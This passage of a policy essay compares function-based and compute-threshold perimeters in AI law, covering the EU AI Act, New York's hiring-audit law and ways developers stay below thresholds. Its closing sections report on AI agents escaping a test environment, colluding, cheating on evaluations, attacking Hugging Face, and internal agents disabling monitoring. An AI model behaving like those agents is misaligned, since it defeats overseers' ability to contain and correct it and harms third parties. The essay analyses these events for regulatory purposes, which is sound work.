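This is evasion, and definitions by composition are vulnerable to it because a manufacturer can change an ingredient and keep the effect that customers want and regulators worry about. A definition based on how a product acts on the brain would be harder to escape, but the FDA would then have to test each product's effects, which is much harder than checking for a chemical. Regulators who replaced a compute threshold with a capability threshold would face a similar problem.

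Congress acted about a year after Puff Bar switched to synthetic nicotine, far faster than the EU dealt with Skype. Synthetic nicotine was on sale in shops, and the words missing from the statute were easy to identify.

### Choosing between neutral and specific rules

Crootof and Ard treat neutrality as a matter of degree. A park could ban AK-47s, all guns, all weapons or any activity that might hurt someone. The narrow rules are clear but leave much more out, while the broad ones make visitors guess whether archery or a vigorous game of football is forbidden. Lawmakers should therefore ask which kind of uncertainty they can better tolerate and who is best placed to resolve it. The legislature keeps most of the power if it writes a specific rule, whereas a neutral rule gives that power to regulators, courts and the regulated companies, which decide later and with more knowledge of the technology.

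That later knowledge is valuable when a technology changes quickly, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible interpretation. American courts widely recognise that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an internet law, is meant to protect free speech online, yet Airbnb has invoked it against restrictions on short-term lets. Crootof and Ard also warn that a broad law can stand in the way of a better one, because legislators may think they have already dealt with the subject or may not want to reopen an old compromise.

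Specific rules have their own political weakness, because a well-organised industry can get a favourable one passed with little public attention. In 2013, after intensive lobbying, California created a separate category for companies such as Uber, with fewer obligations than taxi firms. A specific rule can also outlive its purpose. New York still has a law requiring passenger lifts to have a seat for the operator.

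### What carries over to AI

The main danger of neutral wording is that it can hide a technical assumption. Crootof and Ard give the example of rules that make truck drivers stop to rest, which may apply to every truck but assume that a person is driving. The EU's definition of a communications service similarly assumed that whoever sold a call also carried it. These assumptions are hard to find in advance because they are true when the law is written, so nobody has a reason to question them.

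A law that relies on intended purpose rests on this kind of assumption, that a provider decides what a product is for before selling it. The assumption holds for the small hiring model, but not always for general chatbots and agents. The law's wording can stay the same while fitting fewer and fewer systems, much as happened with the 2002 definition when people moved their calls to the internet.

A compute threshold makes its technical assumption explicit, as a number that anyone can compare with the compute developers now use. When tens of models approach a threshold meant for a handful, regulators and journalists notice. But a threshold's false alarms are much easier to notice than its misses. Companies above the threshold can complain about the burden, while the first sign of a dangerous model below it could be the harm itself.

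Legislators who use a specific trigger therefore need a more general rule behind it, as Ohm says of surveillance law, and a routine for revising it. Koops' mixture of abstract and concrete rules, reviewed periodically, would provide both. Legislators who define obligations by function need regular reviews at least as much, because they can't tell from a definition's wording when it has stopped working. They could require the regulator to check each year for systems that do a regulated job but fall outside the definition, as Skype's free calls did.

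## Which perimeter is easier to evade?

Puff Bar changed an ingredient so it could argue that tobacco law no longer applied. A company can also leave its product unchanged and break the law. AI companies could do either, whether the law uses a function-based perimeter or a compute threshold. Their choice will depend largely on what each option costs and whether a regulator would notice.

### Disclaiming the regulated use

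The easiest way for a provider to evade a function-based law is to prohibit the regulated use in its terms of service. The provider of a general chatbot, for example, can add a line forbidding customers to rank job applicants with it, and change nothing else. Customers who already use it that way will probably continue to do so.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, that sentence would not be enough if the provider's marketing or examples still promoted the use. The provider would have to describe any limit "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all its materials, and its account of what the system does should leave no ambiguity about scope. To rely on a disclaimer, the provider would therefore have to take recruitment out of its adverts and examples, and would probably lose some sales. An insincere disclaimer would also be fairly easy to catch, because an official can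 read the terms of service and the adverts side by side.

A consistent disclaimer is harder to deal with. Suppose the provider removes every mention of recruitment, but employers still use the chatbot to rank applicants. The Commission treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside a system's intended purpose by definition, and the draft's general principles don't oblige the provider to block such requests. The employer may then take on a provider's duties under Article 25, even though it can't retrain the model.

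The provider may not leave an official record either. It has to register its system if it relies on the exception for minor tasks, but not if it decides that it never intended a listed use. The draft leaves that assessment to the provider, under the supervision of national authorities.

Nobody knows yet how well this will work. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and appears not to have published a final version by early December. The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so there are no enforcement decisions on disclaimers yet.

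### Calling the tool an assistant

An employer can also admit that it uses software in hiring but say that a person makes the decision. That claim matters a great deal under New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary and notify candidates.

New York City's AI hiring law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

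If an employer gives the software's score 40% of an applicant's total mark, an interview 30% and a work sample 30%, the law covers the tool. At 35%, 35% and 30%, the score no longer outweighs the interview, so the tool probably falls outside the law unless someone uses it to overrule the interviewer. The employer can make this change with almost no effort, and applicants can't see it. As *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, two employers with identical software can have different duties depending on how much influence they give it.

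Splitting a decision among several tools could have the same effect. An employer might use separate programs to score CVs, recorded interviews and a written test, give each score a quarter of the total mark, and leave the last quarter to a human interviewer. Software would supply three quarters of the result, yet no single score would outweigh the others. The city might treat the three programs as one tool, but its test doesn't clearly require that. No good evidence shows how many employers hire this way, or whether any do it to escape the law.

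The EU's rules make both tactics harder to use, because a tool that profiles applicants stays high-risk even if a person makes the decision or the tool plays only a small part in it.

Companies can also avoid a law by influencing its definitions while it is being written. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that industry lobbying shaped New York's definition of a covered tool.

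### New York's missing audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audits (5% of the sample) and 13 notices (3%). These are early figures. Bias auditing was a new industry then, and some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

The missing audits don't show that the other 95% broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the test, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. The study coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest avoided the requirement lawfully or violated it.

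Employers had a financial reason to post nothing. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year according to the study. Discrimination claims can cost much more, and a published audit could provide evidence for one. A company may be better off not knowing the result of an audit, as with capability tests.

The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, although Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum. Nearly all the audits in the 2024 study reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have posted them.

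Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 116 audits, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law. The city kept no public register, so the search took hundreds of hours. Employers and auditors also tended to post each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers could verify the data they had taken from it.

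In December 2025, after an audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible agency. The agency had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

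That comparison still leaves out the employers most likely to be evading the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that researchers and campaigners had already found that all 32 companies had published audits. An employer that posted nothing could not have been in the sample. They also report that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

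The city agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Its confidence is hard to justify because it relied mainly on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to know whether the law covers the software that scored them.

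Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money and staff, a new research division and a more aggressive commissioner, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It isn't yet clear whether these changes have led to more action over missing audits.

Some employers responded to the law without any enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some avoided the tools altogether. They gave up the regulated activity instead of relabelling it, so this isn't evasion in the usual sense.

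### Staying below a compute threshold

A developer can't escape a compute threshold by describing its model differently, but it may be able to get similar capabilities with less training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that make this possible.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Does it help a developer stay below the EU threshold? |
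|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a smaller model instead of training a new one | Varies | Only if the combined total stays below the line |
| Reusing an existing model to teach a new one | Up to about tenfold | Yes, though generating private synthetic data counts |
| Expanding a trained model by adding parameters | 20% to 76% | Yes, if both stages together stay below the line |
| Spending more compute each time someone uses the model | About a hundredfold, for 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request | Yes, because this compute doesn't count |

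All four are ordinary engineering methods that developers use to save money or improve their products, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a developer chose one to avoid the law. The savings are also rough, because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments designed for other purposes, many of them on models that are tiny by current standards.

Evasion through fine-tuning was mainly a concern under President Biden's executive order, which didn't specify whether fine-tuning compute counted toward its threshold. The EU and California both count it when the original developer does the fine-tuning, so this method of evasion mostly no longer works.

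Reuse is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer trains the 400-billion-parameter model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller model that needs only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos call the unreleased teacher an "incognito" model, and they think whether this route works depends on whether regulators verify compute reports and look for unreleased models. The route is also expensive, because the developer still has to pay for the larger training run.

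Training a model on another model's answers is much cheaper. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that a team of six trained on answers from OpenAI's models. The company with the large model owes any duties that come with the model's size, but the smaller model stays far below the threshold.

A system can perform better without extra training by using more compute when it runs, for example by attempting a problem hundreds of times and keeping the best answer. On the estimates in the table, this could make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform roughly like one trained with 10^26. General performance then levels off, though more compute can still improve results in mathematics and coding. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU threshold, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary approach all do not count this compute.

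The method makes every request more expensive, so it is unattractive for a product with millions of users. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that it may therefore cause less trouble than expected. But the cost is less of a deterrent to someone who needs only a few very valuable answers, as a person planning an attack might.

### Reporting a lower number

A developer could also skip the redesign and understate its compute, since regulators rely largely on developers' own figures. According to Ansari's earlier study of computing hardware, regulators have no independent technical way to tell whether a developer has avoided a threshold by distilling a model or splitting its training across reporting boundaries.

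Hiding a whole training run would be difficult. The 400-billion-parameter model would occupy 16,000 chips for 53 days, or about 20 million chip-hours, and a cloud company would have billing records for all of them. Understating a total that is near the threshold is much easier. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has to underreport by only about 17% to reach the EU threshold. The two accepted ways of estimating compute differ by more than that on average, so the developer might get below the threshold by choosing the lower estimate.

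Outside checks would work best on developers that aren't trying to hide. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training on cloud computers with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster of chips, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

### Closing the loopholes

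Legislators could count compute across related models. For reused models, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest applying the duties whenever the teacher model exceeded the threshold, even if the new model doesn't. This would deal with the incognito teacher, but it could also put the full duties on a team of six with a small model.

They also suggest an alternative, which is to lower the threshold to match the compute saved. The EU's threshold would fall to 10^24 FLOP for reused models and to between 2 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP for expanded ones. A regulator could apply these lower thresholds only if it knew which technique the developer had used. If most developers reuse models in some way, the special threshold would also apply in most cases.

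For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos wanted the American rule to separate routine adjustments from what they call "disguised model retraining". They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model. A model's test loss varies by about 1% anyway, so they required a 2% fall. On the scaling law they used, that takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more. They rounded this up to 15% and proposed counting fine-tuning only above that level, adding up separate rounds so that a developer couldn't split the work into small pieces. The rule has a gap of its own, though. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tune it with another 14%, and end up slightly above 10^26 without any of the fine-tuning counting.

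A rule like this depends on what the developer did, so nobody has to establish the motive. A general anti-avoidance clause, like those in tax law, would instead let a regulator disregard steps a company took mainly to escape a duty. It would work quite well against relabelling. If an employer cut a tool's weight from 40% to 35% the week before an audit was due, and its staff kept hiring the same people, the motive would be fairly clear. The clause would be much harder to use against a developer that distilled a model, because a smaller model is also cheaper to run. There is little evidence on how such clauses would work in AI law.

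The European Commission can designate models below the threshold regardless of which technique the developer used, so it doesn't have to establish the developer's motive. But the Commission or its scientific panel first has to learn that the model exists and how capable it is, which is unlikely if the developer keeps it private.

The Commission has different powers over function-based rules, where it can add uses to the high-risk list and change the conditions of the exception for minor tasks, within limits set by the Act. These powers could close a widely used loophole, but only by changing the rule for every provider. They wouldn't help the authorities catch a provider that had misdescribed its system under the existing rule.

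Outside verification would help most against false compute figures. Cloud companies could check the identity of large customers and count their chip-hours, with warnings as a customer approached a regulatory threshold. Ansari describes a proposal to do this without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could still divide its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share records.

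Checking compute is harder when a model is used than when it is trained. A training run involves a few large customers, while a popular model receives a constant stream of requests, many of them from other software. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes more on users' privacy. Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing this stage and found that commercial companies already use the basic technology for 15 of them. But those 15 are ready only if the company running the model cooperates.

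### Comparing the two

A function-based perimeter is easier to evade. Almost any company can rewrite a product description or adjust the weight of a score, at little cost and without technical skill. Avoiding a compute threshold takes skilled engineers and may make the product worse or more expensive to run. Far fewer companies are close enough to the threshold to try. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Even if that number has grown several times over, a regulator could question each organisation about its training runs, whereas New York could never question every employer.

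Relabelling is also easier to notice if the legal test depends on what a company tells the public. The EU's test mostly does, so when a provider says its tool isn't for recruitment but advertises it for that use, the evidence is on its own website. New York's test depends on how an employer weighs a score, which outsiders can't observe. Legislators who regulate functions can reduce this problem by making companies register any decision that a tool falls outside the law, as the EU does for its exception, and by preserving old entries in a central register.

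A redesigned training run may leave no public trace. The best clue might be that the model performs unusually well for its reported compute, but efficient engineering would have the same effect.

The evidence is limited for both perimeters. Local Law 144 applies in one city and relied on employers to decide whether it covered them and on applicants to complain, so its results don't show how often employers would evade a stricter law. Those results may reflect the weakness of self-assessment more than that of regulating by function, and compute thresholds also rely on self-assessment. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could evade compute thresholds but don't document anyone shrinking a training run to avoid a law. The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, since outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

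## Which perimeter goes out of date sooner?

A perimeter can stop fitting the technology even if every company obeys the law. This happened to the EU's AI Act while it was still being negotiated. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal, which the Commission called "comprehensive and future-proof", based duties on what a system was for and had no rules for a model without a particular use. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people were soon using a single model to write code, draft contracts and ask about rashes.

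### The EU's change of course

Lawmakers responded by adding duties for general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most capable. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that two tiers of rules for models would break with technology neutrality, because the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". Industry groups made much the same complaint. The negotiators agreed on the tiered rules anyway.

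Ojanen, who analysed nine policy documents about the Act, concludes that this departure from neutrality made the Act more durable. He accepts the critics' point that a compute threshold singles out one kind of technology. But he thinks a law's durability depends on whether its rules widen or narrow its coverage as technology changes, and the model rules widened it. He thinks the Act would have been severely outdated without them.

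The three governments could have replied that the original proposal would still have applied whenever someone used a chatbot for a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants. Ojanen answers that the risks of general-purpose models aren't confined to particular uses, and that nobody can predict most uses while a model is in development. By the time a regulator identifies a use, it may be too late to change how the developer trained the model.

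His conclusion is about the law's scope as written. It can't show how well the rules work in practice, because the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on models only since August 2026.

Meyers and colleagues, by contrast, worry that the compute threshold may quickly become a poor proxy for risk, and they want the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, to reconsider it. Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in how the EU regulates models, supported the project, though the paper gives only the researchers' views.

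The two positions are compatible, because Ojanen asks whether the Act should cover general-purpose models at all, while Meyers and colleagues ask whether the 10^25 FLOP threshold identifies the right ones. Ojanen himself notes that the Commission may need to revise the criteria because models such as DeepSeek-R1 took relatively little compute to train. If the threshold no longer identified the right models, the Act would still cover general-purpose models, and the Commission could still designate dangerous ones individually.

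### Agents and the list of uses

AI agents now make the list of uses hard to apply, much as ChatGPT did. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's own software. Suppose a small business asks one to fill a vacancy. The agent writes an advert, ranks the applicants and books interviews. The next day the owner asks it to decide which customers can pay in instalments. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under the EU Act, booking interviews isn't, and deciding who gets credit may be. The rules that apply to the same software could therefore change several times in two days.

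Meyers and colleagues point out that a provider could design its agent to meet the high-risk rules at all times, but the burden would then extend to tasks that legislators never meant to regulate, such as booking interviews. The provider could instead exclude the listed uses, but it would have to stop the agent from engaging in them on its own while working towards a broader goal.

Some of the duties for high-risk systems also fit agents badly. The Act requires appropriate accuracy, which makes sense if a task has a right answer that testers can compare with the system's output. Negotiating a price has no single right answer, and an agent might serve its owner best by withholding information from the other side.

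Covering agents under the rules for models wouldn't solve this. Much of an agent's risk comes from the tools, permissions and goals that its deployer gives it, and training compute doesn't measure these. Meyers and colleagues therefore expect much of the oversight to come from monitoring and incident reporting after release. Agents are hard to fit within either perimeter, but they are a bigger problem for the list of uses because it relies on a stated purpose.

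### Where functions last

Definitions based on function hold up much better for specialised tools. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes hospital software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease then spreads among older people, and the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. The provider retrains the model on new hospital data through overnight updates over about a month, and adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups.

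Changes like these may require a fresh assessment if they amount to what the Act calls a substantial modification. But the software still sorts emergency patients, so the law still covers it without any change to the list. The small hiring model's classification is just as stable.

Tools like these may become more common again. Meyers and colleagues see developers putting more effort into small models for particular tasks, which could make the market more like it was before ChatGPT. The 2021 proposal would have suited that market fairly well.

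### Ability that training compute doesn't measure

A compute threshold rests on the assumption that developers make models more capable mainly by training them with more compute. OpenAI weakened this assumption in September 2024 with o1, a model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers and can often solve harder problems by reasoning for longer.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Since the release of the reasoning model o1, the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason as o1 does. The gap is due partly to compute at the time of use and partly to the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, which the EU counts as training. Even so, in a separate survey of large models, Epoch AI judged that three strong reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and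 o4-mini, each probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. No compute threshold now in force counts the computing used to run agents.

Ansari adds two other ways to gain ability without a larger training run. Developers can give a modest model tools and a lasting memory, or compress an advanced model until it runs on ordinary hardware. He concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. That is fair if "determines" means that nothing else matters much. But larger training runs still help, and Meyers and colleagues, who criticize the threshold, expect models to keep growing in scale and to improve as they do.

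Compression often relies on distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large one's answers. Meyers and colleagues think the small model probably inherits risks from the large one, even if its own training compute is far below the threshold. They read the Commission's guidelines as treating a distilled model as part of the original if the same provider makes it, but not if another company does. If they are right, a competitor can distil a provider's model without taking on the duties that the provider would have for the same distilled model.

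Small models soon catch up with earlier frontier models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers can tune small models to do well on popular benchmarks. A model with 30 billion parameters can fit on such a card when compressed, and training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the EU threshold.

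### Falling costs

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

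How quickly the cost of solving problems falls depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which that cost fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only about threefold on another.

These figures are for running models, so they don't directly show how fast a training threshold goes out of date. Cheaper chips lower the price of an answer without changing the number of operations it takes. A developer may even use extra training compute on a small model to get one that costs less to run.

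The more relevant figure is how much training compute a given ability requires. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that this falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year as developers find more efficient methods. Even the lowest estimate would be a problem for a fixed threshold. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute it requires then falls threefold a year. After *t* years, a developer needs

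10^26 / 3^*t*

operations to reproduce it. After three years that is 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. The first model with this ability was at California's threshold and far above the EU's. Three years later, a new model with the same ability is well below both. It passes below the EU threshold after about 2.1 years. At the highest of Barnett's estimates, that would take about seven months.

Legislators could make the threshold fall automatically each year, but they would have to choose a rate, and a schedule based on the wrong estimate would soon be badly off. If the required compute falls threefold each year, it will be 27 times lower after three years. If it falls tenfold each year, it will be 1,000 times lower.

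There is also a limit to how far regulators can lower a threshold. Barnett writes about a much stricter regime, in which governments ban training runs above a certain size, but part of his argument applies to ordinary safety duties too. If someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, regulators would have no practical way to find every dangerous training run.

### Too many models above the line

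A growing number of models exceed any fixed compute threshold, even though some capable models fall below it. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. Its list ends in mid-2025, so the total is almost certainly higher now. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

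The counts are rough because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI inferred some of its figures from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so models near the threshold could be on either side of it. But many of the models on the list, such as GPT-4, clearly aren't at the frontier any more. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and probably trained it with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. California's higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP leaves out nearly all the models on the list. Only two models with numerical estimates exceeded it, and Epoch AI calls one of those estimates speculative.

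Meyers and colleagues expect the AI Office to need the compute threshold less as it gains experience, because there will be few enough providers to assess individually. That might not hold if there were a few hundred models, although many of them would come from the same companies. Meyers and colleagues also suggest counting a model's users, which is technologically neutral and harder to manipulate. This would work well for risks that grow with a product's popularity, but it would largely miss a model that only its developer uses.

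Regulators can't correct both errors by changing a single threshold. They would have to lower it to keep covering a particular dangerous ability, but raise it to keep up with the current leading models, which the EU's legal standard uses for comparison.

### Export controls on fast computers

American export controls offer the closest precedent for a legal threshold measured in computing operations. In the 1990s, the United States required licences to export fast computers to countries such as Russia and China, which might use them to design weapons. The threshold was set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of a machine's speed, whereas an AI threshold measures the total operations in a training run.

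Officials had to keep raising the performance threshold for US export controls on computers. *Export Controls* (2000), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted five revisions of the controls since 1993. In January 1996, computers sold to civilian buyers in Russia, China and about 50 other countries needed an export licence if they exceeded 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). By August 2000 the threshold for those countries was 28,000. The GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records a further rise in January 2002, from 85,000 to 190,000, about 27 times the January 1996 threshold.

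These revisions kept the controls from covering ordinary commercial computers, but MTOPS remained a flawed measure because engineers could link many slower machines into a cluster. By 2000 they had used readily available parts to build clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold, and no single machine in such a cluster needed a licence. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was outdated and invalid, partly because it also failed to account for new processor designs. A technical committee examined three alternative measures, but none solved the problem of clusters.

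Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory said clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a commercial supercomputer's software did automatically. But they also said that people in China and India had the expertise to build them.

A compute threshold for AI has a similar weakness, which updating the number doesn't address. It measures one training run, as MTOPS measured one machine, but users can get more capability by running a model for longer or combining several models.

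GAO also criticised how officials chose the new figures. The law required the President to assess every military use that the newly uncontrolled computers might have, and how those uses would affect national security. The two reports sent to Congress in 2000 covered only selected uses, didn't explain their effects, and dealt mainly with which computers other countries could already buy. In 2002, GAO found that the justification for the next increase had the same focus. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had already found serious weaknesses in the study behind the 1996 change. The study didn't assess how countries of concern could use the machines militarily.

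AI regulators will face similar pressure to raise a threshold because too many products exceed it. But raising an AI threshold may give up more oversight. A computer rated at 7,000 MTOPS could do roughly the same calculations in 2002 as in 1996, whereas developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of compute every year.

### Who can change the perimeter

The export threshold changed often partly because changing it didn't require a new statute. When Congress wrote 2,000 MTOPS into law in 1997, the text, reproduced in *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*, also allowed for another performance level. The EU similarly lets the Commission change its threshold through delegated acts, which the Commission adopts under an existing law and which Parliament or the member states can block. California's SB 53 leaves changes to the legislature.

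| Part of the perimeter | Who can change it | Routine review |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the EU Act | The Commission, but only within the eight existing areas | Every year |
| The eight areas themselves | Parliament and the member states, through a new law | Every four years |
| The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold | The Commission | No fixed date for changing the figure |
| California's 10^26 FLOP threshold | The state legislature | A state department makes recommendations every year |

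The Commission could add a new kind of hiring tool to Annex III fairly easily, because employment is already one of the eight areas, but it couldn't add a new area for general-purpose agents. Even if lawmakers created one, they would have to describe a use that consists of doing many different things, which would no longer be regulating by use in any helpful sense.

Ojanen thinks these powers help the Act keep up with technology but objects to how much they let the Commission decide. A delegated act gets much less debate than a new law, even though deciding which systems are dangerous enough to regulate is partly political. This objection is stronger for the list of uses than for the compute threshold. Adding a use can impose duties on thousands of companies that had none, while changing the threshold affects a small number of large developers. Even so, raising the threshold tenfold would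 exempt most of the models on Epoch AI's list.

In California, elected legislators decide whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether they should. It has to consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would cover its model, and whether outsiders could check. The legislature can ignore the advice, but a public recommendation at least makes inaction visible. The Commission can leave its figure unchanged without explaining why.

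The compute threshold goes out of date sooner. On the slowest estimate of progress, an ability that once required ten times the EU's threshold falls below the threshold in a little over two years. The EU's list of uses will probably suit hiring tools and hospital software for much longer, but it is harder to fix than the threshold when a new kind of system arrives. Lawmakers could add the rules for ChatGPT relatively quickly only because they hadn't yet passed the Act, and the next such change would need a new law.

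Regulators who revise a compute threshold could avoid the mistake that GAO found in export controls by testing models just below the proposed figure and publishing the results. If the models lack the abilities the law is meant to cover, regulators have a good reason to raise the threshold. If some models have those abilities, regulators need another way to cover them before raising it.

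## What does each perimeter leave uncovered?

Some risks fall outside a perimeter even when every company obeys the law and the law is up to date. A function-based perimeter applies only once somebody uses AI for a service or a decision, so it tends to miss dangers that arise earlier or away from any service. Compute and capability thresholds tend to miss harm that depends mostly on where people use a model, because they apply to the model itself.

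### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep them in an isolated environment, but hundreds got out and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for ways to cheat. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

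These numbers are estimates. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators flagged any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

None of the agents was serving a customer. They weren't ranking job applicants, advising patients or running a power grid, so the EU's list of high-risk uses didn't cover them. If they had broken into an electricity company, the NIS2 Directive, which covers essential services, would have required that company to warn the authorities, but it wouldn't have required OpenAI to do so just because it ran the evaluation.

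### Risks that arise before a service exists

The agents may have learned some of this behaviour during training, since reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if cheating scores well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

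In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the legal commentator Zhang Ying writes that OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communications during testing in May but let training continue, and that this embedded the problem in the model's parameters. METR still treats the cause as an open question. If Zhang is right, the best time to act was in May, two months before the attack and before the model had any users outside the company.

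Function-based duties start too late to prevent a model from learning dangerous tendencies in training. The provider of a hiring tool must test it before selling it, but tests for hiring wouldn't cover a tendency to break into other companies' computers. Only the model's developer could stop the training run or change what it rewards.

Function-based rules leave a similar gap around theft. The AI Act's security requirements for high-risk systems protect a hiring tool against tampering, but they don't cover an unreleased general-purpose model, because it isn't part of any such tool. After a theft, the thief decides what the model does, and a criminal group won't register its uses. A duty to guard the model is therefore useful only if it applies while the model is still on the developer's computers.

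### Models that only their developer uses

Internal deployment is the hardest of these cases for a function-based law because the model is in use. The developer of the unreleased frontier model, one of the four test cases, may use it for months before anyone else sees it.

This work gives the model unusual opportunities to do damage, because it may have access to the company's own code and to the software that monitors the model. According to the state, OpenAI reported in October that it had found internally deployed agents able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A model used for AI research can also pass on its faults. An error or deliberate sabotage in the code that trains the next model could affect every product built on that model, and staff are less likely to notice as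 they hand over more of the work.

The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include writing software or running experiments. Legislators could add AI research and tests of hacking ability like OpenAI's. But the first category would also cover a supermarket analyst who uses a coding assistant to improve a sales forecasting model, because the analyst is using AI to develop AI. The second would cover university researchers who test small models. To exempt them, the law would have to set a threshold for the models' capabilities or training compute, so it would no longer depend on function alone.

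### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

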